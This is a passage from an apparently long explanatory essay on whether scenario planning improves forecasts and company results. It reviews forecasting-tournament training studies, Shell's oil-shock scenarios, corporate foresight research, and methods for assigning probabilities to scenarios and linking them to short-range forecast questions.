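The best test so far comes from a forecasting tournament that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Tetlock helped lead the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers and ran experiments on them. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years.

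In the first year, the researchers randomly assigned almost 1,600 volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Each course took about 45 minutes. The volunteers then answered forecasting questions, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would stop being Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012, and could update their forecasts until a question closed.

People who took the scenario course learned to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. They also learned to look for the main causes, challenge assumptions, and use a best and a worst case to set a range they were 95 per cent sure of. The course warned them against the problems in Tetlock's earlier exercises: predicting too much change, writing incoherent scenarios and giving probabilities that add up to more than 100 per cent. People who took the probability course learned to start from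 how often similar events had happened before, average several estimates and watch for common biases.

The project used the original form of the Brier score. For a question with two outcomes, it is twice the version described earlier, so a forecast of 50 per cent scores 0.50 instead of 0.25. Some volunteers worked alone, some could see other people's forecasts, and some worked in teams. Averaging the scores of these three groups gives the following results for questions that stayed open for at least a month, where lower is better:

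| Training | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Across all questions, people with scenario training were more accurate than people with no training, and people with probability training were more accurate still. Both differences were larger than chance would easily explain. In the table, scenario training makes a visible difference only in the first week. Perhaps it helps people think of possibilities before the news brings them to everyone's attention. But Mellers and colleagues didn't test this pattern separately. Volunteers also chose which questions to answer, so the rows may not compare exactly the same questions.

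The project's researchers later examined 384 volunteers from the first year who had each attempted more than 30 questions. In this smaller group, scenario training improved scores by 11 per cent and probability training by 10 per cent, which was not a reliable difference. A short course in scenario thinking helped in both analyses, but probability training was better than scenario training only in the earlier one.

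An improvement of about 10 per cent is useful but modest. Someone who is always 70 per cent sure, and right 70 per cent of the time, scores 0.42. To improve that to 0.38, she would need to be about 75 per cent sure and right 75 per cent of the time. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock also put the gain from training at about 10 per cent, but he did not think training was the main driver of performance in the long run. He compared forecasting to riding a bicycle, which people learn mostly by doing it.

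These results are compatible with the Canadian exercise. Tetlock's experts filled in branches without such a course, while the volunteers' course covered probabilities as well as scenarios. The volunteers may have benefited from thinking of new futures, from the warning that probabilities must add up to 100 per cent, or from the warning not to predict too much change. Nobody tested these separately. After the first year the project merged the two courses, so its later results can't isolate the effect of scenarios either.

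In the fourth year, trained forecasters labelled their explanations with the principles they had used. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) reports that only one principle, comparing the event with similar past events, was associated with significantly better forecasts. Thinking about wildcards, which is closer to what scenario writers do, was not. The sales manager would make such a comparison by asking how many ten-year periods in the past century included a deep cut in city budgets. However, forecasters chose their own principles, so they may have used comparisons mostly on easier questions.

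### The reply that scenarios are not forecasts

Many scenario planners would object to scoring the forecasts of people who have read scenarios, as all of these tests do. A scenario describes something that could happen, so it isn't wrong if it doesn't happen, and a company that prepares for "high turbulence" hasn't made a mistake if the dollar stays stable. Even Goodwin and colleagues write that scenarios are not forecasts.

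One question in the tournament supports this view. In September 2011 the volunteers were asked whether a confrontation involving government forces in the South or East China Sea would kill anyone by the end of the year. The best forecasters started at roughly 20 per cent, which matched how often such events had happened, and gradually lowered their forecasts. On 11 December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coastguard officer to death. Trained teams scored 1.44 on this question, about what a constant forecast of 15 per cent would have scored, and did worse than untrained people working alone.

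A low probability was still a sensible forecast. But a coastguard commander who read 15 per cent as "it won't happen" would have had no plan for a violent arrest at sea. A scenario describing such an arrest could have led him to change how his crews boarded fishing boats, without his needing to know whether the chance was 10 or 30 per cent.

The reply doesn't cover the claim that scenarios reduce overconfidence, which is partly a claim about accuracy. Goodwin and colleagues found that both forecasts and decisions were worse.

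Scenarios can also change the probabilities that managers act on, even if nobody writes those probabilities down. Under the assumptions of the earlier parts-orders example, the sweeper company should expand its plant at once if the true chance of "tough times" is 20 per cent. If a workshop full of vivid stories about budget cuts leaves managers feeling that the chance is 45 per cent, they will source machines overseas instead and give up an average of $3.4 million.

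A company that picks the strategy with the smallest regret is less exposed to this problem because the rule uses no probabilities, but the company still has to decide which futures to include. Mechanical Dolphin's *The Only Winning Move* (2020), an interview with the foresight scholar Peter Scoblic, criticizes planners who treat the future as if nothing could be known about it. These planners can never be wrong, but they also can't tell the company why it should prepare for budget cuts rather than for cities that abolish streets. Scoblic and Tetlock have argued for using scenarios and probability forecasts together.

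### From a few months to ten years

The students forecast one week ahead, and questions in the tournament stayed open for an average of 102 days, but the sweeper company has to decide on a plant it will use for more than a decade. Kokotajlo notes that political events seem somewhat predictable up to two years ahead but much less so after five, ten or 20 years, and that the tournament doesn't directly show which methods work over such periods. The organisers also chose questions for which reasonable probabilities lay between 10 and 90 per cent, which excluded most of the rare upheavals that scenario planners care about.

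Still, forecasting skill seems to carry over somewhat between time horizons and kinds of question. LeCompte says that in Tetlock's earlier research, people who did better on short-term forecasts also did better on long-term ones. Kokotajlo adds that volunteers accurate on one kind of question tended to be accurate on others, which suggests that they had learned general skills and not just tricks for questions about the next few months.

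A few researchers have scored much longer forecasts. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scores forecasts that experts made in 1988 and 1997, some for as far as 25 years ahead. The forecasts covered subjects that change slowly, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie. Specialists did better than other experts on the spread of nuclear weapons but not on borders. Accuracy also fell faster with time on subjects where specialists had no advantage even at short range.

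Tetlock and colleagues' last result suggests how a company can use managers' short-term accuracy to judge their long-term forecasts, although they did not test scenario planning. If the sweeper company's managers can't forecast next year's city budgets better than an outsider, they have little reason to trust their feeling about budgets in year ten, with or without a scenario. Their long-term forecasts of how quickly cities replace their machines deserve more weight if their short-term forecasts on that subject are consistently good.

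Some of the findings about scenarios probably carry over better than others. Inflated probabilities should be at least as common over ten years as over one, because a longer period leaves room for more stories. A team that has studied a decade of budget cuts and recoveries may be less prone than the students to follow the latest figure, although it could still do so in a workshop held just after a bad year.

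The gain from scenario training is harder to extend to managers' long-term decisions. The volunteer forecasters received scores, saw questions close and could revise their answers as news arrived, but managers who commit $17 million to a plant get no such feedback before they have to decide. However, the gain was clearest in the first week of a question, when forecasters had the least information, and managers facing a ten-year decision also lack information, for much longer.

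## Whether organisations that use scenarios do better

Scenarios could improve a company's results even if they made no one a better forecaster. For example, they could lead managers to prepare for a future they would otherwise have ignored. Supporters usually point to Shell and the oil shock of 1973. In *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (2017), Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles and concluded that the method owes much of its popularity to this one company.

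### Shell and the oil shock

Wack's team wrote its first four global scenarios in 1971. In one of them, the oil-producing countries tripled their take from each barrel when they renegotiated their agreement with the oil companies in 1975. The scenarios covered a wide range of futures and were internally consistent, but according to Wack, Shell's top managers could not base any strategy on them.

In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios. Three began with a disruption to the oil supply in 1975. The other three assumed that there would somehow be enough oil, and the team used them to show managers how much would have to go right. One required three "miracles": huge discoveries in every oil region, producing countries willing to pump as much as consumers wanted, and no war or accident that called for spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave the necessary discoveries a 30 per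 cent chance in each region. If there were five regions and their outcomes were independent, the chance of success in all of them would be 0.3⁵, or about one in 400.

This time top managers paid attention, and Shell warned the governments of the main oil-consuming countries. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios. His team tried again in 1973, treating a steep price rise as certain and only its date and size as uncertain. That October, war broke out in the Middle East, Arab producers imposed an embargo and the price of oil soared. Wack admits that these events convinced any managers who still had doubts.

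Schoemaker and Phadnis say in MIT Sloan Management Review that Shell ignored its prescient early scenarios because a small group of planners in London had not involved enough top leaders. Wack also considers the first attempts a failure, but he says scenarios began to matter with the 1973 set. Schoemaker and Phadnis say the deeper impact came later, from scenarios that senior leaders felt were their own.

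Wack says a new oil facility typically takes five years to bring into service, so nothing Shell decided in early 1973 could have given it different refineries by the embargo in October. Any advantage from the scenarios must have come mainly from responding faster afterwards. Wack says Shell did respond faster, because it had given more power to its national companies. But he also says Shell was already decentralised compared with its rivals, so it might have adapted faster without scenarios.

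Peter Schwartz, who ran Shell's scenario team in the 1980s, wrote in his 1991 book that Shell rose from one of the weaker of the seven big oil companies to one of the two largest. By sales, however, it was already the second largest before the oil shock. Wack's article doesn't compare Shell's profits with those of its rivals. The editors add in a note that in 1981 Shell sold its excess oil before prices collapsed, while other companies were stockpiling. One good decision doesn't show how often Shell's scenarios led it to the right choice.

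The case therefore shows that planners can see a major change coming and still struggle to get their colleagues to act, but it can't show how much Shell gained. Comparing decision centres within the company would have been more informative. If the third of centres that acted on the scenarios had later earned more than the rest, that would have been some evidence of a benefit, although those centres may also have had better managers. Balarezo and Nielsen add that Shell had unusual amounts of money, staff and data, and needed years of repeated attempts, so a smaller company might not get the same results.

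### Do companies that use scenarios earn more?

Balarezo and Nielsen found only two studies of scenario planning and company performance. In the first, Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) studied two British industries. Phadnis and colleagues report that companies using scenarios grew faster, earned a higher return on capital and were more profitable. Balarezo and Nielsen call the support for better financial results mild and note that scenario users did worse on some non-financial measures. They also criticise the small sample and the lack of controls for other influences.

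The main problem is that stronger companies may be more likely to use scenarios, and even a large sample would not solve it. Suppose there are 100 companies and scenarios have no effect. Twenty of the companies are well managed and earn a 12 per cent return on capital, and the other 80 earn 8 per cent. If 12 of the well-managed companies and 16 of the others use scenarios, the users earn an average of 9.7 per cent and the non-users 8.4 per cent. A researcher who saw only the averages might credit scenarios with a gain of 1.3 percentage points.

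In the second study, Visser and Chermack (2009) interviewed top managers at nine companies and found some evidence that scenarios contributed to performance. However, managers who have paid for a scenario exercise have a reason to believe it worked. Balarezo and Nielsen also doubt that the nine companies can be compared, because their scenario processes were so different.

### Foresight in 2008 and profits in 2015

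Rohrbeck and Kum (2018), in *Corporate foresight and its impact on firm performance*, took the better approach of measuring companies' practices first and their results seven years later. In the autumn of 2008 they surveyed large European multinationals, and 83 gave usable answers. They scored how well each company looked for signs of change, interpreted them and tried out responses, then compared the lowest of the three scores with how complex and volatile the company's surroundings were. About 36 per cent of the companies had the level of foresight they needed and were labelled "vigilant", while 48 per cent had too little and 16 per cent had too much.

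In 2015 the researchers had profit figures for 70 of the companies. Vigilant companies made up 63 per cent of those that outperformed their industry and 24 per cent of those that underperformed. The vigilant companies' average profitability was 16 per cent, compared with an industry average of 12 per cent. Among the 42 companies listed on a stock exchange, the market value of vigilant ones had grown by 75 per cent on average, compared with 25 per cent for all 42.

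Respondents answered the survey in 2008, so the 2015 results can't have influenced their answers. The pattern was also reversed in 2008, when the outperforming companies were less well prepared than the underperformers. Rohrbeck and Kum argue that if vigilant companies were simply well run, they should have been ahead in 2008 too. This is reasonable, but profits in a year of financial crisis are a poor guide to how well a company is run.

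The reversal may be partly a return to normal. Companies tend to do better after an unusually bad year and worse after an unusually good one, whether or not they use foresight. Rohrbeck and Kum report that 40 per cent of vigilant companies moved into a higher performance group, compared with 9 per cent of the others, but more of the vigilant companies had started near the bottom, where they had room to rise. A low share price in 2008 would also exaggerate later growth. A return to normal can't explain the whole reversal, though, because it would only bring the two groups level, and the vigilant companies ended up ahead.

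The samples are also small. Rohrbeck and Kum did not calculate how easily chance could produce their results, and counted any difference above 15 per cent as significant. If the outperformers and underperformers each numbered about 14, the main result would be nine vigilant companies in one group and three in the other. Chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in 20. Rohrbeck and Kum also do not explain why 13 companies had no profit figures. If some of them had gone bankrupt or been bought, leaving them out could have changed the results considerably.

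The study's main weakness as evidence on scenario planning is its questionnaire, which never mentions scenarios and includes items about good management in general, such as whether people share information freely. The researchers also chose only companies that already practised foresight, so they could not compare them with companies that did not. The study found a promising correlation, but it may have little to do with scenarios. This is weaker than Rohrbeck's claim, in Aarhus University's *Corporate foresight improves company performance*, that the study clearly demonstrates that companies benefit a great deal from preparing systematically for the future.

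### Before and after the workshops

Thomas Chermack, a professor at Colorado State University, has taken a different approach with his colleagues. They run scenario projects for organisations and survey the participants before and after. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, surveyed 170 people from ten organisations, along with a comparison group of 44 who did not take part in a project. Everyone rated statements about how they make decisions on a five-point scale. The average scores were:

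| Decision-making style | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent on others | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

These are large changes for a questionnaire that is supposed to measure habits. The comparison group makes it less likely that the changes arose simply because people answer differently the second time. But its members were volunteers who were not randomly assigned, and they began with a much lower rational score. Participants also knew what the workshops were for and had spent hours with the people surveying them. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have given the answers they thought desirable.

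The changes may not be improvements either. The statements behind the rational score include double-checking sources and making decisions in a logical and systematic way, so a lower score means participants reported doing less of this. Bodin and colleagues see the change as a move towards creative thinking, but a company about to spend $17 million on a plant might prefer managers who double-check their sources. Nobody examined the decisions participants later made.

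In a later study, *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019) asked 42 participants from four organisations how well their organisation could notice and respond to change, before and after about four months of scenario work. The answers did not change significantly on any of four measures. There was no comparison group, and the sample was slightly smaller than the 45 the researchers had wanted. They also gave the second survey at the end of the last workshop, before anyone had time to use the scenarios. The result is therefore weak evidence against a benefit, but it shows that participants don't automatically report improvement in whatever they are asked about.

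Balarezo and Nielsen describe similar problems in earlier studies. One study that linked scenarios to organisational learning had nine respondents. In another, 129 people in eight organisations thought their organisation had become better at learning, but the study did not test whether anyone had learned anything.

### How exercises fail

Scenarios could improve a company's results only by changing what it does, and many exercises don't lead to any change. The leaders of NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected their planning team's scenarios at a retreat in 2006. One scenario described the centre as an "integrator" that would link NASA with commercial and international partners. But according to Chermack and colleagues' 2026 overview, leaders began to accept this idea during and after the retreat, and the centre later formed alliances, appointed a chief technologist and adopted some of the scenarios'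 vocabulary.

González and Heracleous, who studied the case, conclude that scenarios can change an organisation even after its leaders reject them. The lead researcher had spent more than three decades inside NASA, which gave the study access to discussions an outsider would have missed. But in 2006 NASA also began paying private companies, including SpaceX, to develop cargo spacecraft, and this could explain the change instead. The centre would probably have had to work with such companies even without a scenario about them.

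The NASA team was chosen from outside the leadership so that it would think differently. This probably made its scenarios more original, but it also meant the leaders had no part in them. Shell's London planners had the same problem, and Schoemaker and Phadnis think Shell's later, more influential scenarios were perhaps less farsighted. A company may have to accept slightly less original scenarios if it wants its leaders to use them.

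A scenario exercise can also fail because the company wants a document rather than help with a decision. Wade and colleagues found that many of the 24 large Australian companies they studied treated climate scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise for their public reports. The companies, from six sectors exposed to climate change, used such different temperatures, data and assumptions that investors could hardly compare them. Only some reported definite changes to their investments, business models or risk management. Wade and colleagues also warn that a company may learn little from the work if it leaves it to consultants.

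The researchers could see only what companies had published. Some companies may have used scenarios to choose investments without disclosing it, to keep it from competitors. Others may have exaggerated how much they used them. Still, a company whose main aim is to satisfy a reporting rule has little reason to write a scenario that makes its strategy look bad.

Sometimes the people who write scenarios lose confidence in them. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe an American transport company whose senior managers had lively discussions about the future of electric trucks but hesitated to present their scenarios to top executives. One engineer said they were trained to argue from evidence, and that the scenarios might sound like fiction. The managers could have presented a decision instead, such as how many diesel trucks to order, and used the scenarios to show when each choice would go wrong.

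Balarezo and Nielsen list further causes. Powerful participants may push others towards the future they prefer. Companies may be unclear about what they want from the exercise, or expect a single workshop to produce a strategy. The scenarios can also depart too little from the past. When van Notten and colleagues reviewed 22 sets of scenarios, only half included a sharp break with the past. For a dissertation, Balarezo followed the scenario process at one company and identified psychological and social barriers that kept lessons from passing between levels of the hierarchy.

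All these explanations come from case studies, and researchers usually looked for the cause after they knew the exercise had failed. Powerful managers and vague aims are also common in companies where scenarios succeed. To find out which causes matter most, someone would have to record these conditions at the start of many exercises and then see which exercises led to a decision.

### Making the practice last

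Schoemaker and Phadnis think scenario planning fails when a company does it in isolation. They recommend combining it with five other practices: flexible strategies, continuous monitoring, an organisation that can change course quickly, training in decision-making, and strong leadership. The sweeper company could apply this by reviewing its indicators every quarter and deciding on the second stage of its plant at the same meeting. The scenarios would then affect a decision already on the agenda, so nobody would have to remember to read them.

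The evidence for this advice consists of cases. Planners at Alchemy, the chemical producer, interviewed global and regional leaders and read more than 200 documents, and their scenarios still influenced the company's supply chain projects three years later. This suggests that it helps to involve the people who will carry out a strategy, but Alchemy differed from the failed cases in many other ways. Schoemaker also founded a company that specialises in scenario planning, so he has a commercial interest in the subject as well as long experience of it.

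Some findings from larger groups fit the advice. Rohrbeck and Kum used a questionnaire to ask companies whether their foresight was continuous and linked to strategy, research and marketing, and those that scored well for their circumstances later did better. The agility survey also fits, since Schoemaker and Phadnis don't expect scenarios alone to make an organisation quicker to respond. But neither study tested the six practices together.

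The advice would also be hard to disprove as it stands. If a company adopts all six practices and its scenarios still have no effect, a supporter can say that the leadership was not strong enough. A company can avoid this by defining success in advance, for example as the scenarios changing at least one of its five main decisions within two years. Linking scenarios to existing meetings is the practice most worth trying first, because it requires few resources and directly addresses the problem at the water utility, where managers did not know what to do with the scenarios.

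### A trial that could settle the question

To find out whether scenarios improve results, researchers would need to randomly assign some companies to use them. Economists have run a randomised trial of management advice with textile firms in India. A similar trial of scenarios could begin with a development bank offering free strategy help to medium-sized manufacturers. Half of those that accepted, chosen at random, would get a scenario project. The other half would get an ordinary strategic review with the same number of days and equally good consultants. If both groups improved equally, the benefit would come from taking time to think about strategy, not from scenarios.

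The trial would have to be large, because profits vary for many reasons. Suppose companies' average return on capital over the next seven years has a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gain of 2 points. By the usual formula, the number of companies needed in each group is

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (8 ÷ 2)² ≈ 250

or 500 in all. With only 40 in each group, they could reliably detect only a gain of about 5 points, which is more than most companies could hope for. Taking each company's earlier profits into account might halve the number needed.

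Researchers should also record whether companies make different decisions after the workshop. They could collect each company's investment proposals from before and after the project. Judges who don't know which group a company belongs to could then count the options it considered and the commitments it could reverse. If the scenario group earned more but made the same kinds of decision as the other group, the researchers should suspect that the difference in profits was due to chance.

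The results must count every company in its assigned group, even if it abandons the project or goes bankrupt. Otherwise the scenario group might look successful only because its failures had dropped out.

The results also depend on timing, because scenarios are partly a form of insurance. Over seven calm years, companies that kept their options open might earn slightly less than the others. The researchers should therefore define a shock before the trial starts, perhaps a 20 per cent fall in an industry's sales within a year, and compare the two groups separately in the industries that suffer one.

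The same trial could test the advice on making scenarios last. Of the 250 companies with a scenario project, 125 chosen at random would also get quarterly monitoring meetings tied to their budgets. With groups this small, the researchers might not detect a difference in profits, but after three years they could count how many companies in each group still used their scenarios to make decisions.

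## Putting probabilities on scenarios and joining them to forecasts

The sweeper company has already given its scenarios probabilities, to compare strategies and to decide how much a rise in repair orders should worry it. Many scenario planners would object. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson (2021) argue in *Seven Sure-fire Ways to Do Scenario Planning Badly* that using probabilities is bad practice, because scenarios are meant for radically uncertain conditions, where probabilities are impossible to use. Forecasters reply that a company can't decide how much to spend on preparing for a future without some idea of how likely that future is.

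### Why scenario planners resist numbers

A forecaster can give rain a 30 per cent chance because a rain gauge will show whether it rained. Scenarios are rarely so well defined. Suppose city budgets fall by 5 per cent, the dollar swings and no European manufacturers arrive. Some managers would call this "gradual adjustment", others "high turbulence", and others neither. Nobody can judge whether 60 per cent was a good estimate for a scenario without being able to tell whether it happened. The company's three scenarios also don't cover every possible outcome, so their probabilities need not add up to 100 per cent.

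Detail causes another problem, because each added event makes a story less probable, as in the Ohio factory example. Fildes, in *Scenarios, strategic conversations, and forecasting*, concludes that combining events and trends in one story inevitably produces an unlikely scenario. If a manager takes the question "how likely is this scenario?" literally, she should therefore give a very small number for every one, which won't help her choose between them.

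Planners also worry about how managers will use the probabilities. If the company's executives hear that "gradual adjustment" has a 60 per cent chance, they may treat it as the forecast and stop reading the other two scenarios.

A deeper objection is that nobody can know the probabilities of some events. In *Scenario analysis to support decision making in addressing wicked problems*, Wright, Cairns and colleagues (2019) accept probabilities that people can work out from first principles, as with dice, or from how often similar events have happened. But a strategy's success may depend on an event that is unique or that nobody has thought of.

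The economist George Shackle proposed a different measure, which *Potential Surprise Theory as a theoretical foundation for scenario planning* adopts. A manager rates how surprised she would be by each outcome. These ratings don't have to add up to a fixed total, so she can add a fourth scenario without changing her ratings of the other three. With probabilities, she would have to lower the others to make room for it. However, she can't use degrees of surprise to calculate an average payoff.

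### Why silence doesn't remove the weights

A company that refuses to assign probabilities to its scenarios still has to choose a strategy, and the choice implies probabilities. Suppose a manager thinks "gradual adjustment" is one possibility and the other two scenarios are equally likely to each other. With the payoffs used earlier, if she prefers the full expansion because of its average payoff, she must believe that "gradual adjustment" has more than a 57 per cent chance. If she won't give a figure, her colleagues can't tell whether they disagree with her about city budgets or about how much risk the company should take.

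In *Future Indices*, a paper from a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, Page, Aiken and Murdick (2020) argue that the best policies work in every scenario, but that preparing for everything is expensive. It therefore makes sense to hedge less as one scenario becomes more likely than the rest.

Scenario planners also judge likelihood without admitting it. Ramirez, Lang and Peterson want companies to have an early warning system that keeps their scenarios up to date. A warning is useful only if it makes some futures look more likely than others. Many planners prefer to call a scenario "plausible", but the 264 people in Derbyshire and colleagues' house-price experiment understood "plausible" and "probable" in similar ways. A planner who rejects a scenario as implausible has probably made a rough estimate of its probability.

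The objection about unique events is too strong for short periods. The forecasting tournament described earlier asked about one-off political events, and the best volunteers gave probabilities that were much better than guesses. The objection is stronger for ten-year forecasts, where there is far less evidence of skill. The worry about favourites is reasonable, but managers also pick favourites when they have no probabilities, often the middle scenario or the most vivid one. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding probabilities makes this better or worse.

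### Scenarios of roughly similar likelihood

Some planners take a middle position. Peter Schwartz and Thomas Chermack advise teams to choose scenarios of roughly similar likelihood, so that managers can't dismiss any as far-fetched. Read loosely, this advice would allow probabilities of 20, 35 and 45 per cent, but not 1, 9 and 90 per cent. A team that follows it doesn't need to publish the figures.

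This is a sensible rule for a workshop, but the team has to estimate the probabilities to follow it. The rule can also lead a team to drop an unlikely future that would ruin the company. If the sweeper company would go bankrupt in a future with a 2 per cent chance, it should consider insurance or a larger cash reserve, even though that future is far less likely than its other scenarios.

### Emissions scenarios as a test case

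Climate researchers have argued for more than 20 years about whether to put probabilities on scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate research, published 40 scenarios of greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100 and declined to give any of them a probability. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* the following year. He argued that policymakers needed to know how likely dangerous warming was, and that if experts didn't estimate it, less qualified people would. Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on human choices, and that the kind of probability used in natural science doesn't apply to such choices.

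The use of a later scenario, RCP8.5, suggests that Schneider was right about how people would behave. RCP8.5 was the highest of four emissions pathways that researchers developed for climate models around 2011. It too had no probability, but many studies presented it as "business as usual", which readers took to mean the likely future. In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because the pathway required a fivefold increase in coal use by the end of the century. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues defended RCP8.5 the same year, finding that it matched total emissions since 2005 to within 1 per cent and was still the best match up to the middle of the century.

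The two sides were partly talking about different dates, since a pathway can fit well until 2050 and badly by 2100. Giving a probability for a stated quantity in a stated year would have made this obvious. The designers of scenarios for the next generation of climate models have since had to consider likelihood too, and judged emissions that high implausible.

But Grübler and Nakicenovic had a point about human choices. Governments may cut emissions in response to emissions scenarios, so an expert who gives a single probability has to guess how her readers will respond. She could avoid this by giving one probability assuming current policies continue and another assuming governments keep their promises. The sweeper company has less of a problem because its actions won't affect the dollar's value.

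### Giving probabilities to regions

A team can answer the complaints about gaps and detail by assigning each probability to a region, meaning all the futures that meet a stated condition. Each story is then one example from its region. The regions must not overlap, and together they must cover every possible future.

The sweeper company's two-by-two matrix didn't meet these conditions, because it had no place for a stable dollar. Suppose the team calls the dollar strong if its average value over the next ten years is above today's, and weak otherwise. It calls technological change major if at least a quarter of the sweepers sold in year ten are electric or driverless, and minor otherwise. Every future would then fall into exactly one of the four cells.

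The team first estimates that the dollar has a 40 per cent chance of being strong. It then asks how likely major change would be in each case. With a strong dollar, foreign firms could sell their small electric machines cheaply, so the team says 30 per cent. With a weak dollar, it says 20 per cent. Multiplying gives the probability of each cell (all these figures are invented):

| | Major technological change | No major change | Total |
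|---|---|---|---|
| **Strong dollar** | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.40 |
| **Weak dollar** | 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 | 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 | 0.60 |
| **Total** | 0.24 | 0.76 | 1.00 |

The four probabilities add up to 1 whatever the team answers, which prevents the inflated totals that Tetlock's experts produced. The team also has to say how the two uncertainties are connected. If it had ignored the connection and used the overall 24 per cent for major change in both rows, its probability for a strong dollar with major change would have been 0.4 × 0.24 = 0.096, which is a fifth too low.

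The 12 per cent for that cell covers every way the dollar could be strong and technology could change, and the story about the European factory in Ohio is only one of them. If that story made up a third of that probability, its own probability would be 4 per cent.

The team can easily recalculate when it revises one estimate. If it raises the chance of a strong dollar to 60 per cent and leaves the other estimates alone, the top row becomes 0.18 and 0.42, and the bottom row 0.08 and 0.32. The most likely cell is now a strong dollar without major change.

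In ten years, someone can also score the forecast. Under the tournament's form of the Brier score, the original probabilities would score 0.38 if the dollar is weak and no major change occurs, and 1.10 if the dollar is strong and major change occurs. A team that gave each cell 25 per cent would score 0.75 in either case.

The cells are broad, however. A weak dollar without major change could go with deep budget cuts, which would make the expansion lose money, or with large increases, which would make it do well. The company therefore can't give each cell a single payoff until it either divides the cells further by budget or averages over the possibilities.

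A team that wants to keep its existing scenarios can add a category for everything else. The three decision scenarios might get 48, 16 and 16 per cent, with the remaining 20 per cent for "other". Derbyshire and colleagues trace this idea to a 1981 paper on risk by Kaplan and Garrick, but warn that unlisted outcomes can still surprise a team that admits they exist. They want the team to think of more possibilities and move them out of "other". Meanwhile, the category stops managers from dividing 100 per cent of their belief among the three scenarios.

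### Short questions about a distant future

Forecasts about even a well-defined region may take ten years to resolve, which is too long for forecasters to learn from their mistakes. In *A Better Crystal Ball*, Scoblic and Tetlock (2020) propose that a team write scenarios as usual, then work out which events over the next year or two would suggest that each one is unfolding. The team turns these events into a cluster of questions and asks skilled forecasters for probabilities. As the forecasts change and the questions resolve, the team revises its view of the scenarios and writes new questions.

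Each question has to pass the "clairvoyance test", which requires that someone who could see the future be able to answer it without asking what it means. "Will European competition increase?" is too vague to pass, but it could be replaced with "Will a European manufacturer have signed contracts with sweeper dealers in at least five American states by 31 December next year?"

Scoblic and Tetlock illustrate the method with four scenarios for China in 2050 from RAND, a research institute. The scenarios range from "Triumphant China" to "Imploding China". The questions for judging whether China was heading towards the triumphant scenario included whether it would control Itu Aba, an island held by Taiwan, by the end of 2020, whether its economy would grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023, and when its state broadcaster would have more weekly viewers in Africa than Voice of America.

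The growth question was a poor choice. China's economy had last grown that fast in 2010, so the answer was almost certain to be no under any scenario, and actual growth of about 5 per cent did little to show which one was unfolding. A question about 4 or 5 per cent growth would have been more informative, because forecasters could reasonably have disagreed about it.

American intelligence services have watched for signs of this kind since the early 1960s, when they listed actions that might precede a Soviet attack, such as large troop movements. Scoblic and Tetlock think question clusters improve on such lists. Exact wording makes it harder for people to see only what they expect, and a varied set of questions keeps a single dramatic event from determining the conclusion. Most importantly, a forecast can change before the event happens.

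Suppose the sweeper company asks whether three of the ten largest American cities will order small electric sweepers by the end of next year. The team thinks the chance is 50 per cent if major technological change is coming and 10 per cent if it isn't. It currently gives major change a 24 per cent chance. By Bayes' rule, a "yes" would raise the probability of major change to 61 per cent and a "no" would lower it to 15 per cent.

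The team's own estimates imply a "yes" about 20 per cent of the time. If forecasters later raise their probability to 50 per cent, the team can average the two results:

0.5 × 61% + 0.5 × 15% = 38%

The chance of major change has risen from 24 to 38 per cent, although no city has ordered anything yet. But this calculation works only if the news that changed the forecast affects the scenario's probability solely by changing the likely answer to the forecast question. If the forecasters raised their forecast because a federal grant would pay for those cities' machines, the orders would be much weaker evidence about the rest of the market.

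The weak point is the link between the question and the scenario. Forecasters can show they are good at predicting city orders, but the 50 per cent and 10 per cent are the team's guesses, which nobody can score until it is clear whether the scenario happened. If the team had guessed 20 per cent instead of 50, the same forecast would have implied a 30 per cent chance of major change.

People are also bad at recognising which events matter. Scoblic and Tetlock cite a study of almost two million American diplomatic cables from the 1970s, which found that diplomats often misjudged the historical importance of current events. Axios' *A new science of prediction* adds that journalists ignored the 2012 paper on CRISPR, a gene-editing technique whose discoverers won a Nobel Prize eight years later. A varied cluster of questions reduces the harm from one bad choice, but the people choosing the questions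 share the diplomats' weakness and may leave out the event that matters most.

The method relies on short-range questions because, according to Scoblic and Tetlock, even the best forecasters do little better than random guessing three to five years ahead. Their view is too pessimistic for some subjects. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2023) reports that a decision-maker who acted whenever experts saw at least a 30 per cent chance of nuclear proliferation within five years would have caught 82 per cent of cases, with false alarms in 4 per cent of the others. For a rare event, that still means many false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 such forecasts concerned countries that later proliferated, she would have acted correctly on about eight and needlessly on about 40.

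### An early trial at Georgetown

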